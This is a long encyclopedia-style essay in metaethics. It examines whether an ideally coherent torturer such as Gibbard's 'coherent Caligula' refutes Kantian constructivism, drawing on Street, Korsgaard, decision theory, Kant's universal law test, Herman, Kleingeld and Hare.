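# The Coherent Caligula and Other Consistent Villains as Counterexamples to Kantian Constructivism

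## Who are the consistent villains, and what are they meant to refute?

The coherent Caligula is an imaginary character in moral philosophy who values torturing other people above everything else. He is named after the Roman emperor who ruled from AD 37 to 41, whom ancient writers describe as cruel and mad, but the imaginary Caligula is sane. He knows all the relevant facts, he takes the means that his ends require, and none of his values conflicts with any other. Philosophers call such an agent ideally coherent. When he sends a prisoner to the rack and enjoys it, he is acting fully in line with his own values, and no amount of further thinking would lead him to regret it.

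Almost everyone thinks that Caligula does something terrible, but it is harder to say whether he is also making a mistake, and if so, what mistake. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that anyone who acts for reasons is thereby committed to morality, whatever he wants, so a contented torturer must have made an error in his thinking. Caligula and a few characters like him are meant as counterexamples to that view.

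Descriptions of the coherent Caligula vary slightly. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, he values torturing others for fun above all else. In Barros's *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (2019), his only policy in life is to maximise the suffering of others. Only the maximiser would step aside for a more efficient torturer, but most of the arguments apply to both characters.

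### Reasons, and where they come from

The dispute is about normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action, whether or not they move anybody. They differ from reasons that only explain an act, as when someone says that Caligula tortured a senator because he was drunk or because he likes the sound of screaming. Some normative reasons depend on what a person wants. Good coffee, for example, is a reason to go into a café only for someone who likes coffee. A categorical reason applies to an agent whatever he wants or values. Most people suppose that a stranger's agony is a categorical reason, and that it applies to Caligula however much he enjoys torture.

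What could make it true that he has such a reason? In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2010) put the question in secular terms, asking whether we value things because they are valuable, or whether they are valuable because we value them.

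Moral realists give the first answer. They hold that there are truths about what we ought to do that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and robust realists add that these truths do not reduce to natural facts. Constructivists give the second answer, that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the standpoint of someone who values things, and that no normative facts exist independently of that standpoint. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) note that some philosophers count constructivism as a kind of realism, and Barros reports that Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist, has called her position "procedural realism". But if realism requires moral truths to be independent of attitudes, constructivism is not a form of it.

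Contemporary constructivism largely began with the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1980 that the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would agree to in an imagined meeting where nobody knows who he is or what he deeply cares about. Caligula poses little threat to this kind of theory, which Street calls restricted constructivism. Rawls assumes that the parties are free and equal, which already implies a good deal about how people should treat each other, and he does not try to derive it from a torturer's values. Caligula is a problem for thoroughgoing constructivism, Street's own concern, which covers every reason there is and therefore cannot assume any at the start. It can appeal only to the agent's own values, the facts, and formal conditions such as consistency.

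On Street's 2008 definition, which Guardo classes as subjectivist in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. A Harvard seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), works through the basic case, in which a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and the only way to get there is by plane. According to Street, she cannot hold all this clearly in mind and also judge that she has no reason whatever to board a plane. So she has a reason to board one from the standpoint of her own judgements, even if she does not know that flying is the only way.

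It follows that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Suppose Caligula wants to torture as many people as he can, and burns the grain ships without realising that they feed his future victims. He has then acted against his own reasons, as Street understands them, because he will have fewer people to torture.

An agent's values can also conflict. The handout's example is Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. Unknown to her, the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street gives priority to the judgement that is more deeply the agent's own, meaning the one she holds more strongly and that is more central to her values as a whole. For Beth, that is the judgement about living a long and healthy life, so she should not eat the chili. The same rule applies to Caligula. Torture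 is central to what he values, so if he had a passing qualm about a particular victim, his commitment to torture would take priority.

Street then divides thoroughgoing constructivists by whether they expect this kind of scrutiny to lead everyone to the same conclusions. Kantian constructivists claim that every valuer's standpoint, whatever its content, leads to moral requirements. Humean constructivists, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume and including Street herself, deny this because they think what follows depends on the particular values one starts with. Walden says the Kantian relies on "practical reason as such", a universal and perfectly generic faculty that agents share however much their characters differ. The Humean thinks such a generic faculty settles far too little to establish moral requirements for everyone.

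Most of the villains are meant to refute the Kantian argument that Korsgaard (1992) made in her Cambridge lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*. Baker (2016), in *Contingency in Korsgaard's Metaethics*, sums up her aim as showing that people who value anything incur moral obligations, and adds that she has no answer to someone who values nothing. A man who cared for nothing would therefore be no counterexample, because her argument was never meant to apply to him. Caligula is a candidate because he cares passionately about something and organises his life around it.

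*Applications in Metaethics* objects that Street misreads Korsgaard when she treats the two of them as sharing one theory and differing only over what survives scrutiny. Carla Bagnoli, who defends the Kantian side, argued in 2019 that the theories have different purposes, since the Kantian one is an account of the authority of moral obligations and was never a formal analysis of what valuing is. Both may well be right about how to classify the theories. But Korsgaard does hold that something in Caligula's own standpoint counts against torture, so he is still a test of her view.

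### Three claims that cannot all be true

The problem that Caligula raises can be put as a conflict between three claims.

- *Standpoint*: whatever reasons a person has follow from his own practical standpoint, that is, from the whole set of his judgements about what is valuable and what counts as a reason.
- *Universality*: everyone has a reason not to torture people for fun.
- *Villainy*: there could be a person whose practical standpoint is fully coherent and gives him no such reason.

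Standpoint and Villainy together imply that Universality is false. If all of Caligula's reasons follow from his standpoint, and his standpoint contains nothing against torture, then he has no reason to refrain from it. Any two of the three claims are compatible, so rejecting any one of them removes the inconsistency, and each of these three responses has defenders.

The Kantian rejects Villainy because she thinks Caligula as described is impossible. On her view, in valuing anything he has already accepted something that torture violates, and if he does not see this, he has not thought far enough. If the argument works, she has a categorical reason against torture that does not depend on independent moral facts. But her claim covers every possible valuer, so one coherent exception would refute it, even if nobody like Caligula ever lived. Her opponents, however, cannot establish Villainy simply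 by asserting that Caligula is coherent, since the dispute is about whether the description holds together once someone works through his values in detail.

The Humean rejects Universality. Street accepted in 2009 that an ideally coherent Caligula would have no reason not to torture people, though her view doesn't require her to like him or leave him free. Barros reports that most constructivists are unwilling to accept this, and that they often cite Caligula as their reason for seeking a different view. Dale Dorsey, for example, proposes a "minimal core" that would keep such figures from being on a par with everyone else, and Karl Schafer expects some convergence among rational agents.

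Street's allies disagree about this result. Barros thinks she is right to accept it. Mitchell, who also defends Humean constructivism, considers in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2023) a coherent, well-informed and imaginative agent whose values direct him to creep up on people at night and slash them to pieces. Mitchell argues that the theory can avoid the counterintuitive verdict. The two positions cannot both be right, and Barros's seems to me the more natural reading of the definition.

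Barros also cites surveys in which participants often denied that one side of a moral disagreement must be wrong. In one survey, they denied it more readily the more the two sides' cultures differed. These results only weakly support giving up Universality, because by Barros's own account a large minority of participants answered the other way, and no one has yet run the experiment with Caligula as the example.

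The realist rejects Standpoint. She holds that the prisoner's agony counts against the torture whatever Caligula thinks of it, so he can be perfectly coherent, with no flaw in his reasoning, and still be wrong, just as someone can hold consistent but false beliefs about the shape of the earth. But she must explain what these independent truths are and how anyone comes to know them, a task constructivists set out to avoid.

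The realist can also question whether Standpoint is as neutral as it looks. Street presents her constructivism as a description of what valuing involves, with no built-in assumptions about what matters. *Applications in Metaethics* finds a gap in the Rome example between "by her own lights she has a reason to board" and "she has a reason to board". Suppose Anna judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and that flying is the only way. By Anna's lights, Ben has a reason to board a plane, but nobody would infer that he really has one. The inference seems better when people judge their own case, and the handout does not deny its conclusion there, but the inference still depends on a substantive view about where reasons come from. If the handout is right, Standpoint is one normative conviction among others, and the realist may weigh it against her conviction that Caligula ought to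 stop. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) has since raised five further objections to constructivism's supposed strengths.

Universality, as stated, is a weak requirement. Caligula would satisfy it if he had even one faint reason to spare his prisoner, however much his delight in torture outweighed it. Kantians want more than this, because they think moral requirements are binding and not just minor considerations to be weighed against others. If they showed that Caligula's standpoint gives him some reason for mercy, they would therefore refute Villainy but would still need to show that morality binds him.

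### Where the villains came from

Hume described a precursor in 1751, the "sensible knave", who generally keeps the rules of honesty but cheats whenever cheating is safe and profitable. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that would convince such a man.

The modern series starts with the American philosopher Allan Gibbard. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he imagined a coherent anorexic, a woman who prefers to starve to death for the sake of a trim figure and whose preferences are consistent with one another. She is not a villain, since she harms only herself. Her case illustrates the difference between being consistent and being sensible without bringing in morality.

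The villains proper come from replies to Korsgaard. Her lectures were published as a book in 1996 with a response by the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, who gave the example of a Mafioso living by his code. Korsgaard had traced a person's obligations to his practical identity, the description under which he values himself, and Cohen's Mafioso values himself as a Mafioso. Gibbard (1999) reviewed the lectures for the journal *Ethics* in *Morality as consistency in living*, and most later writers trace Caligula to this review.

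Bagnoli attributes the coherent Caligula to Gibbard's 1990 book, without a page number, but Barros cites page 145 of the 1999 review of Korsgaard. Barros's attribution is better supported, because it gives an exact reference and because a consistent torturer is the kind of example a critic of Korsgaard needs. Bagnoli may have been thinking of the coherent anorexic, which appears in the 1990 book.

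Gibbard did not intend his Caligula example to support moral realism. According to a review of his later book *Reconciling Our Aims* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats moral questions as questions of planning, about what to do and what to feel guilt or resentment over, and recognises no moral facts except perhaps in a deflated sense. He can therefore reject Standpoint without believing in an independent moral order. On his view, to say that Caligula ought to stop is, roughly, to plan not to torture even if one were Caligula. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quasi-realists, who take this general line, side with realists on the Euthyphro question but disagree with them about what a moral judgement is.

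Street named these characters "ideally coherent eccentrics" in the subtitle of a 2009 article. The article's title character comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Street defends the possibility of such a man, as she does that of Caligula. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, discusses her point that if the man's indifference ends at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. Street distinguishes two ways of understanding the man, and the post argues for a third.

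## Can there be a fully coherent agent who values torture?

On Street's definition, as Guardo quotes it, X is a reason for an agent A to do Y if, and because, the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". Nothing else makes X a reason, so if Caligula judges that a prisoner's screams are a reason to tighten the rack, his judgement is true as long as it survives a check against his other judgements. Whether such a Caligula can exist depends on how much that check involves.

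### Valuing and wanting

The definition concerns judgements, which Street distinguishes from mere desires. *Applications in Metaethics* reports her view that to value something is to judge that one has reason to promote it. A blog post, *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), summarises her example of the difference. Suppose a patient will die unless a surgeon amputates her diseased leg. There is nothing odd about her wanting to live but having no desire at all for the amputation. But if she knows that only the amputation will save her, and insists that she has no reason whatever to have it, she cannot really be judging that she has conclusive reason to stay alive.

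*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes Street as saying that someone who knowingly sees no reason to take the necessary means "is not making a normative judgment". This is a stronger claim than saying that the patient is irrational. Similarly, a chess player who knows the rules and still moves his rook diagonally has stopped playing chess.

Caligula must therefore take himself to have reason to pursue torture, not merely enjoy it, and he must accept what pursuing it requires, such as paying the jailers and staying alive.

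### Putting Caligula through the tests

Suppose Caligula has not yet thought his values through, and starts with these six judgements:

- Torturing people is worth more than anything else, for its own sake, and I have conclusive reason to do as much of it as I can in my lifetime.
- I have conclusive reason to torture every prisoner in the palace.
- I have conclusive reason to leave my old tutor unharmed.
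- I have conclusive reason to torture a popular senator tonight.
- I have no reason to hide any of this from my guards.
- I have more reason to torture the Gaul than any other prisoner, because he suffers the most.

The tutor is one of the prisoners in the palace, so Caligula cannot torture them all and leave the tutor unharmed. Street's rule is that the deeper judgement takes priority. Caligula's feeling for the tutor is only left over from boyhood, so he tortures the tutor too, and becomes worse by becoming more consistent.

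The senator is safer, because if Caligula harms him, the guards will find out and kill the emperor, as officers of the guard killed the historical one, and the torture will end. *Applications in Metaethics* states the rule that Street needs here. Someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to pursue an end also has conclusive reason to take the necessary means, unless this conflicts with something that she more deeply judges she has reason to do. Caligula has no deeper commitment than torture, and he must stay safely in power to keep torturing people for the rest of his life. So he has conclusive reason to let the senator go home and to keep the guards away from the cellar.

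The Gaul was born unable to feel pain and has been pretending to suffer. Caligula preferred him on the grounds that he suffers the most. This is false, so the judgement fails whether or not Caligula ever finds out.

In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) bases tests of this kind on what the agent herself values. In his example, Laura orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. He counts this as a mistake by her own standards, on the assumption that her standpoint gives her reason to be well informed. He treats imagination the same way, as something an agent may value and then fall short of. Caligula has good reason to be well informed, since errors like the one about the Gaul waste his time. He can also be imaginative, because he enjoys vividly picturing a victim's pain, even though doing so might make another man stop.

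The remaining question is whether Caligula's values are stable under reflection. Suppose he learns that he became cruel only by copying his great-uncle Tiberius. This would trouble someone who valued forming her own views, but Caligula doesn't care where his tastes came from. He also values torture for its own sake, so no discovery about its effects would remove his reason for valuing it. If he instead valued it because he thought it pleased the gods, he would lose that reason when he stopped believing in them.

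Caligula has now given up his judgements about the tutor, the senator, the guards and the Gaul. He still values torture above everything else, and he is a more careful torturer than before. His restraint towards the senator is genuine, but it would end if he hired guards who didn't mind.

The verdict in the tutor's case depends on Street's depth rule, and *Applications in Metaethics* questions whether that rule is purely formal. Street replies that the question is about this agent's reasons, and that in an important sense we should identify an agent with his strongest and most central values. The handout objects that this is itself a normative claim, because it assumes that a person's reasons depend on who he is.

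The handout also finds an inconsistency in the definition. A judgement is supposed to be scrutinised from the standpoint of the agent's *other* judgements, but the depth rule also counts how strongly he holds the judgement being tested. If only his other judgements counted, a few mild affections might be enough to overturn Caligula's love of torture, however strong it was. The handout recommends dropping the word "other", which lets his love of torture survive scrutiny.

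*Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) gives a more exact account of what follows from an agent's values. Schwartz and Velasco discuss Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street says that "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows from within Ann's point of view. Schwartz and Velasco object that Ann deliberates about grass and calculators and concludes *to buy a calculator*, without drawing any conclusion about her reasons.

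They therefore define "ought" in terms of plans. An agent's beliefs and plans entail a further plan if the agent carries it out in every possible world where the beliefs are true and the existing plans succeed. Ann ought to buy a calculator if her beliefs and plans entail buying one. Caligula plans a lifetime of torture, and believes correctly that harming the senator would cut it short. In every world where that belief is true and the plan succeeds, he leaves the senator alone, so by the same definition that applies to Ann, he ought to leave the senator alone.

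### What decision theory allows

Decision theorists define consistency more precisely, as a property of preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences obey four axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, called a utility, so that she always prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

- *Completeness*: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent.
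- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Here are possible utilities for Caligula and for a kindly physician.

| Option | Physician | Caligula |
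|---|---|---|
| Release the prisoner | 1 | 0 |
| Leave him in his cell | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Torture him | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between release and torture | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin toss gets 0.5 in both columns because it gives an even chance of 1 or 0. The physician would leave the prisoner in his cell rather than toss the coin, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Caligula would toss it, since 0.5 is more than 0.1. Both agents' preferences satisfy all the axioms.

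Each of Caligula's numbers is 1 minus the physician's, so his preferences are the reverse of the physician's. Reversing any preferences that obey the axioms gives preferences that also obey them. Any two options remain comparable, and the ranking remains transitive. An option that lay between two others still does, and it is still exactly as good as the same gamble between them. Independence also holds, because it applies to "better" and "worse" in the same way. So for every consistent benefactor there is an equally consistent villain with the opposite preferences, and no axiom of this kind could exclude the villain without also excluding the benefactor.

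The axioms do rule out cyclic preferences. Suppose Caligula preferred torturing the prisoner to leaving him in his cell, leaving him there to releasing him, and releasing him to torturing him. He would pay a small fee for each exchange and end up where he started, with less money. To avoid this, he has to drop one of the three preferences, but the axioms don't determine which one.

John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the axioms can't rule out even circular preferences on their own. A man with such preferences can always say that releasing a prisoner he might have tortured is a different outcome from releasing one he might have left in his cell. If these are different outcomes, there is no circle. Broome thinks we need principles about which differences it is rational to care about to block this reply. A Kantian might find this encouraging, because if it can be irrational to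 care about a difference between outcomes, perhaps it can also be irrational to value hurting people. But a principle against cruelty would be a new premise about what matters, and Caligula's mistake would no longer be inconsistency.

### Is he intelligible?

Some philosophers would say that we don't understand the description of Caligula as well as we think. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could make sense of a stranger whose language she doesn't know. She has to work out what he means, believes and wants all at once, from what he says and does. Davidson argued that she must start by assuming the stranger is mostly right by her standards, and in the 1980s he extended this argument to values. If she translates the stranger as prizing what she finds worthless and avoiding everything she finds good, she should suspect her translation. On this view, there is a limit to how strange someone's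 values can be.

Street cannot dismiss this kind of argument outright, because she too denies that some people are really valuing anything. On her view, the patient who sees no reason for the amputation fails to value her life, and someone with sufficiently strange ends might likewise fail to value them. Street would answer that her restriction concerns only the form of valuing. Ann's passion for grass is bizarre, but we can easily recognise it as a passion and see that a calculator would help her.

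Caligula is easier to interpret than Ann. He wants to stay alive and keep his power, he dislikes being in pain, and he knows that his victims dislike it too, which is why he tortures them. Davidson requires a great deal of agreement overall, but not agreement about torture. The argument is more of a threat to the Caligula whose only policy is to maximise suffering, since he shares much less with his interpreters. Hopster suggests that constructivists should decline to call fully coherent agents with very bizarre judgements *moral* agents. But they would still be agents with values and reasons, which is all that the counterexample requires.

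A related objection comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe held that wanting something involves seeing it as desirable in some way. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud but can say nothing about what he would get out of it, we don't understand him. Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good", looks like an extreme case, and so does someone whose highest value is torture.

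Caligula can say that he tortures people because it is fun and makes him feel powerful. Anscombe thought that even Satan's words could make sense, if the good he saw in evil was that it kept his will unsubmissive. David Velleman complained in 1992 that this makes Satan too well-meaning, since he ends up pursuing something he thinks good, and a real Satan might want evil precisely because it is bad. Street's Caligula need not want torture because it is bad. He values it, so he sees the screams as counting in favour of what he does. He therefore satisfies Anscombe's condition, which requires a person to see something desirable in what he wants but does not require him to be right about it. Requiring him to be right would assume a standard of goodness beyond his own values, and constructivists deny that there is one.

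A more practical objection is that nobody is like this. A human Caligula would have had a nurse and sisters, and probably some friends he would miss. Hopster points out that human beings share most of their evolutionary history and many needs, so he expects their values to overlap widely. He also thinks that ideal coherence is rare among people. If a real emperor thought hard about everything he cared about, he might well find that his affections were more central to him than his cruelty, and by Street's rule he should then give up the cruelty.

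This may be a good prediction, but the Kantian claim is about every possible valuer, however unlikely. Street holds her own theory to the same standard and thinks a theory of value must handle hypothetical cases well.

But describing a coherent Caligula does not prove that he is possible. People can talk about the largest prime number without noticing that there cannot be one. Euclid's proof shows where the contradiction lies. To show a similar contradiction in Caligula, the Kantian needs to find a commitment that Caligula cannot avoid and that torture violates. Requirements such as being logically consistent, taking the means to one's ends, being fully informed and reflecting do not supply one.

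### Does he judge torture good, or does he just love it?

Michael Bratman questioned in 2012 whether an agent's value judgements make up her standpoint at all. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, explains the problem by contrasting two accounts of what a standpoint is. One, which goes back to Gary Watson and includes Street's view, holds that a person's standpoint consists of what she judges worthwhile. The other, Harry Frankfurt's, holds that it consists of commitments of the will, such as what she loves and her policies about how to deliberate.

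Whether a torturer is coherent can depend on which account is right. An emperor might judge torture worthless but love it wholeheartedly and always put it first. Mitchell-Yellin says that judging dancing worthless undermines a person's judgement that wanting to dance is a reason to go to a dance party. By the same reasoning, Street should say that the emperor has no reason to torture unless he gives up his low opinion of it. If Frankfurt is right about standpoints, the emperor may already be a coherent torturer.

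Bratman argues that we should look to the will because many of the commitments that shape our decisions, unlike value judgements, are not meant to be correct for other people too. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between caring for his sick mother and joining the Free French. The young man can decide to join without thinking that someone else in his position would be wrong to stay at home. Likewise, people who love their children don't think that strangers are mistaken not to love those children as much.

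Mitchell-Yellin replies by distinguishing between judging something valuable and valuing it. He judges that a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but he has no wish to live it and isn't sad to miss it. Following Samuel Scheffler, he says that to value something is to judge it valuable, to be emotionally attuned to it, to see reason to be, and to have certain motivations. He proposes that an agent's standpoint consists only of the value judgements that go with valuing in this sense, which makes the standpoint personal.

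He also denies that the commitments Bratman has in mind demand less of other people in practice. Someone who judges the ascetic life worthwhile thinks that others should respect it and not outlaw it, without thinking they must live that way. According to Mitchell-Yellin, Sartre's young man expects the same respect for his decision to join the resistance.

This second argument doesn't seem to work for Caligula. He can love torture without thinking that anyone, especially the prisoner, ought to respect his choice, and he can use force against people who object. So a commitment of the will need not involve a demand for respect, and Bratman's contrast holds in at least this case.

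The distinction between judging and valuing may still be enough to save Street's account, and she has good reason to want it saved. If an agent's standpoint consisted of loves and policies, her theory would derive reasons from psychological facts that are not judgements about reasons or value, which is the kind of reduction she hopes to avoid. A coherent Caligula seems possible on either account.

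### When judgements conflict

An ideally coherent Caligula has no conflicting judgements, but Street's definition also has to cover people who do. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the example of someone choosing lunch. She judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup, though she knows she can't have both. For Street, two judgements in such open conflict are not genuine judgements, so neither creates a reason. Both dishes are cheap and nourishing, but on Street's theory this counts in their favour only if the diner takes it to. So the diner seems to have no reason to order either.

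The depth rule does not help, because the diner holds both judgements equally weakly. Her earlier judgement that she ought to have something for lunch doesn't give her a reason to choose either the soup or the salad, because Street's principle only gives people reasons to take *necessary* means, and neither dish is necessary for lunch.

According to the article, the principle would imply too much if it were extended to sufficient means. Suicide is a sufficient means of ending one's hunger, so anyone who ought to relieve her hunger would have some reason to kill herself, even if she firmly judges that she has none. If Street made an exception for anything the agent judges she has no reason to do, Street would have no principled ground for refusing the same exception for necessary means. The woman bound for Rome would then turn out to have no reason to go there if she saw no reason to board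 a plane because she didn't know she had to fly.

So on Street's theory, Caligula has plenty of reasons while a confused diner has none. The same problem arises with serious choices. If an emperor were equally convinced that he ought to torture his sister and that he ought to protect her, he would apparently have no reason to do either.

Street could reply that people sometimes do hold openly conflicting judgements, and that each judgement then provides some reason. That is probably the more natural thing to say about the diner. But Street would then have to give up the claim that open conflict stops a judgement from being genuine, which she used to show that the patient who sees no reason for the amputation does not really value her life. Street would need another explanation of why anyone who values an end has reason to take the means. Caligula's only reason to spare the senator depends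 on that explanation, because he spared him as a means of keeping his throne.

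## Can Caligula will his principle as a universal law?

Kant thought that reason demands more of a person than consistency among his own values. He must also be able to will the principle he acts on as a law for everyone. Kant believed that even wicked people feel the force of this demand.

In the last part of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that even the most hardened scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning at all, wishes he were a better man when someone shows him examples of honesty, or of kindness that involves great personal sacrifice. Only his inclinations hold him back, and he would like to be rid of them. But Caligula has met plenty of honest and kind people, and he does not envy them.

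Taken by itself, Kant's remark is a claim about human psychology, and he gives no evidence for it. A single cheerful torturer would refute it. But Kant doesn't use the scoundrel to prove anything, since he has just finished his proof that the moral law binds us. *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard 2024) quotes the preceding sentence, in which Kant says that ordinary practical reasoning "confirms the correctness of this deduction". By a deduction he means a demonstration that a principle has authority over us. If his deduction succeeds, we should expect even scoundrels to feel some pull towards morality. If it fails, the scoundrel's wish doesn't show that morality binds him, because he might have picked it up from his upbringing.

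Kant first works out what the content of a moral law would have to be, then argues that rational beings must obey it. Caligula could dispute either step.

### The universal law test

The first version of the law is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, including both the action and its purpose. To test a maxim, he imagines living in a world where everybody acts on it as a matter of course. Then he asks whether he can will that world and his own action together.

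A maxim can fail Kant's universal law test in two ways. It leads to a *contradiction in conception* if nobody can coherently conceive of a world in which everyone acts on it. Kant's example is a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he could not get a loan by making one. A maxim leads to a *contradiction in the will* if such a world is conceivable but no rational agent could will it. Kant's example is a man who resolves never to help anyone. People could live like that, but every human being has ends that he cannot achieve alone, so the man cannot will a world in which nobody would help him.

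*Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard, 1985) compares three accounts of what is contradictory about the lying borrower's world. On the logical account, the borrower imagines making a kind of promise that no longer exists there. On the practical account, which Korsgaard prefers, he wills an end and also a world in which his means to it would not work. On the teleological account, he uses promises against their natural purpose, which is to create trust. All three accounts lead to the same verdict on the borrower, but they differ on violence.

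### Torture for everyone

Caligula's maxim is "I will torture anyone I can when it delights me". In a world where this is a universal law, people torture whomever they can overpower, whenever they would enjoy it. This world is horrible but coherent. Torture depends only on the laws of nature, so it remains possible however many people practise it, whereas promising is a convention that dies out if too many people abuse it. So there is no contradiction on the logical account. There seems to be none on the practical account either, since Caligula's victims would still scream and he would still enjoy it.

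The teleological account looks more promising, because someone could say that pain exists to protect the body and that torturers misuse it. Kant makes a similar argument against suicide, but Korsgaard objects that a man who wants to die need not care what his instincts are for, and by the same reasoning Caligula need not care what pain is for.

She tries to extend the practical account to violence with an example that she admits is silly. Someone who is second in line for a job considers murdering his more successful rival. If this were the standard way of getting jobs, anyone who wanted his job would murder him in turn, so he could not keep it. More generally, to want something is to want to be secure in having it, and nobody would be secure in having anything if everyone used violence.

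Whether this applies to Caligula depends on what he wants. If he wants an evening's entertainment, he has already had it by the time anyone comes for him. Korsgaard concedes that killing for revenge or out of hatred escapes her argument because the killer wants an immediate result, not a lasting condition. She also refuses to assume that the killer wants to get away with it. If the argument rested on that assumption, it would imply that a killer who did not mind being punished had done nothing wrong.

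A Caligula who plans a lifetime of torture needs to survive to carry it out. In a world where people torture whomever they can, he would have to fear any guard who enjoyed torture. But under the imagined law, people torture only when they would enjoy it, and if hardly anyone else would, Caligula's world stays much the same. Whether he can will his principle as a universal law then depends on other people's tastes, and Korsgaard says that Kantians want a test that does not need such information.

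Even where the security argument works, it seems to miss what is wrong with torture. Korsgaard later remarked in *Mill, Kant, Griffiths, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* that general insecurity is bad for everybody, so it cannot explain the particular wrong a murderer does to his victim. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* similarly objects that what is wrong with killing someone does not seem to be that it is unfair to do it while everyone else refrains.

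### What an agent has to will

Barbara Herman wrote *Murder and Mayhem* (1989) after noticing how little Kant says about violent wrongs. *A Contradiction of the Right Kind* (Kleingeld 2018) sets out her argument against the maxim of killing whenever that is necessary to get what one wants. Herman grants that a world of such killers is conceivable, since Hobbes described one. But she argues that anyone who wills anything must also will the conditions under which he can go on acting, and one of these is that other people treat his existence as a limit on what they may do. He therefore cannot will a world in which anyone may kill him for convenience.

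The same reasoning covers torture, which can destroy a person's ability to act. Caligula needs a sound body and mind to run his cellar. He cannot consistently will both that he keep them and that anyone who wants to may destroy them. It no longer matters how many people would want to, because he cannot will that his safety depend on their tastes.

This answer puts the duty not to torture in an odd category. Kant matched contradictions in conception with perfect duties, which allow no exceptions, such as the duty not to make lying promises. He matched contradictions in the will with imperfect duties, which leave us some choice about when and how much to do, such as the duty to help others. If the duty not to torture is imperfect, then perhaps Caligula may torture occasionally, as long as he does not adopt torture as a policy.

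Kleingeld replies that the latitude applies only to good maxims. She describes a medical student who has resolved to help others but helps no one for a week because she is studying for her exams. Her brother, who is also studying, has resolved never to help anyone, and would kill an injured hiker to stop her knocking at his door. The sister is postponing one duty for the sake of another, but the brother is acting on a maxim that fails the test, which Kant never permits. If Kleingeld is right, Caligula may not torture anybody, whichever kind of contradiction his maxim produces.

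Herman also separates two kinds of violence, according to *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics*. Coercive violence is an attempt to take over the victim's will, and she thinks it produces a contradiction in conception, as deception does. Other violence only obstructs the victim's will or damages his body, and produces a contradiction in the will. On this view, Caligula violates a perfect duty if he tortures a senator to find out where the silver is, but only an imperfect duty if he does it because he enjoys the screams. If perfect duties are the stricter ones, torture for silver is worse than torture for fun, which is hard to believe.

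### Caligula rewrites his maxim

Caligula can try to pass the test by narrowing his maxim to "I will torture anyone I can when it delights me, provided that I am an emperor born at Antium on the last day of August". Everyone could adopt this maxim, but only Caligula would ever act on it, so his own powers would be safe.

Kantians usually reply that a maxim is the principle a person really reasons from, not whatever description he finds convenient. Caligula would go on torturing people if he lost his throne or learned that he was born in September, so neither his rank nor his birth month belongs in his maxim. Korsgaard makes a similar point about an example from Paul Dietrichson, in which a mother resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. Low weight is not recognisably a reason for killing a child, so the resolution is not a proper maxim until we know why the weight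 matters to her. Kleingeld suspects that people who kill for convenience usually act on a very general principle, perhaps that of putting their own interests above everyone else's.

A Caligula who narrows his maxim just to pass the universal-law test is cheating. But an emperor might sincerely believe that his rank entitles him to torture people, and that he would lose this right if he lost the throne. His maxim would then really be that emperors may torture people, and we could only ask whether he accepts being tortured by the next emperor.

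### The fanatic who accepts the result

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare built a moral theory on questions of this kind. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be ready to prescribe the same thing in every case with the same general features, whichever position he occupies. A creditor who says he ought to have his debtor jailed must therefore agree that his own creditor ought to have him jailed, and most people would withdraw the judgement rather than agree to that.

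Hare then imagined presenting a Nazi with convincing evidence that the Nazi and his wife are Jewish. The Nazi could answer that in that case he and his family should go to the camps too. Hare conceded that the Nazi can say this without contradicting himself, and that no argument from consistency will move a man who says it sincerely. He took comfort in thinking that very few would, because most Nazis had never seriously imagined themselves in their victims' place.

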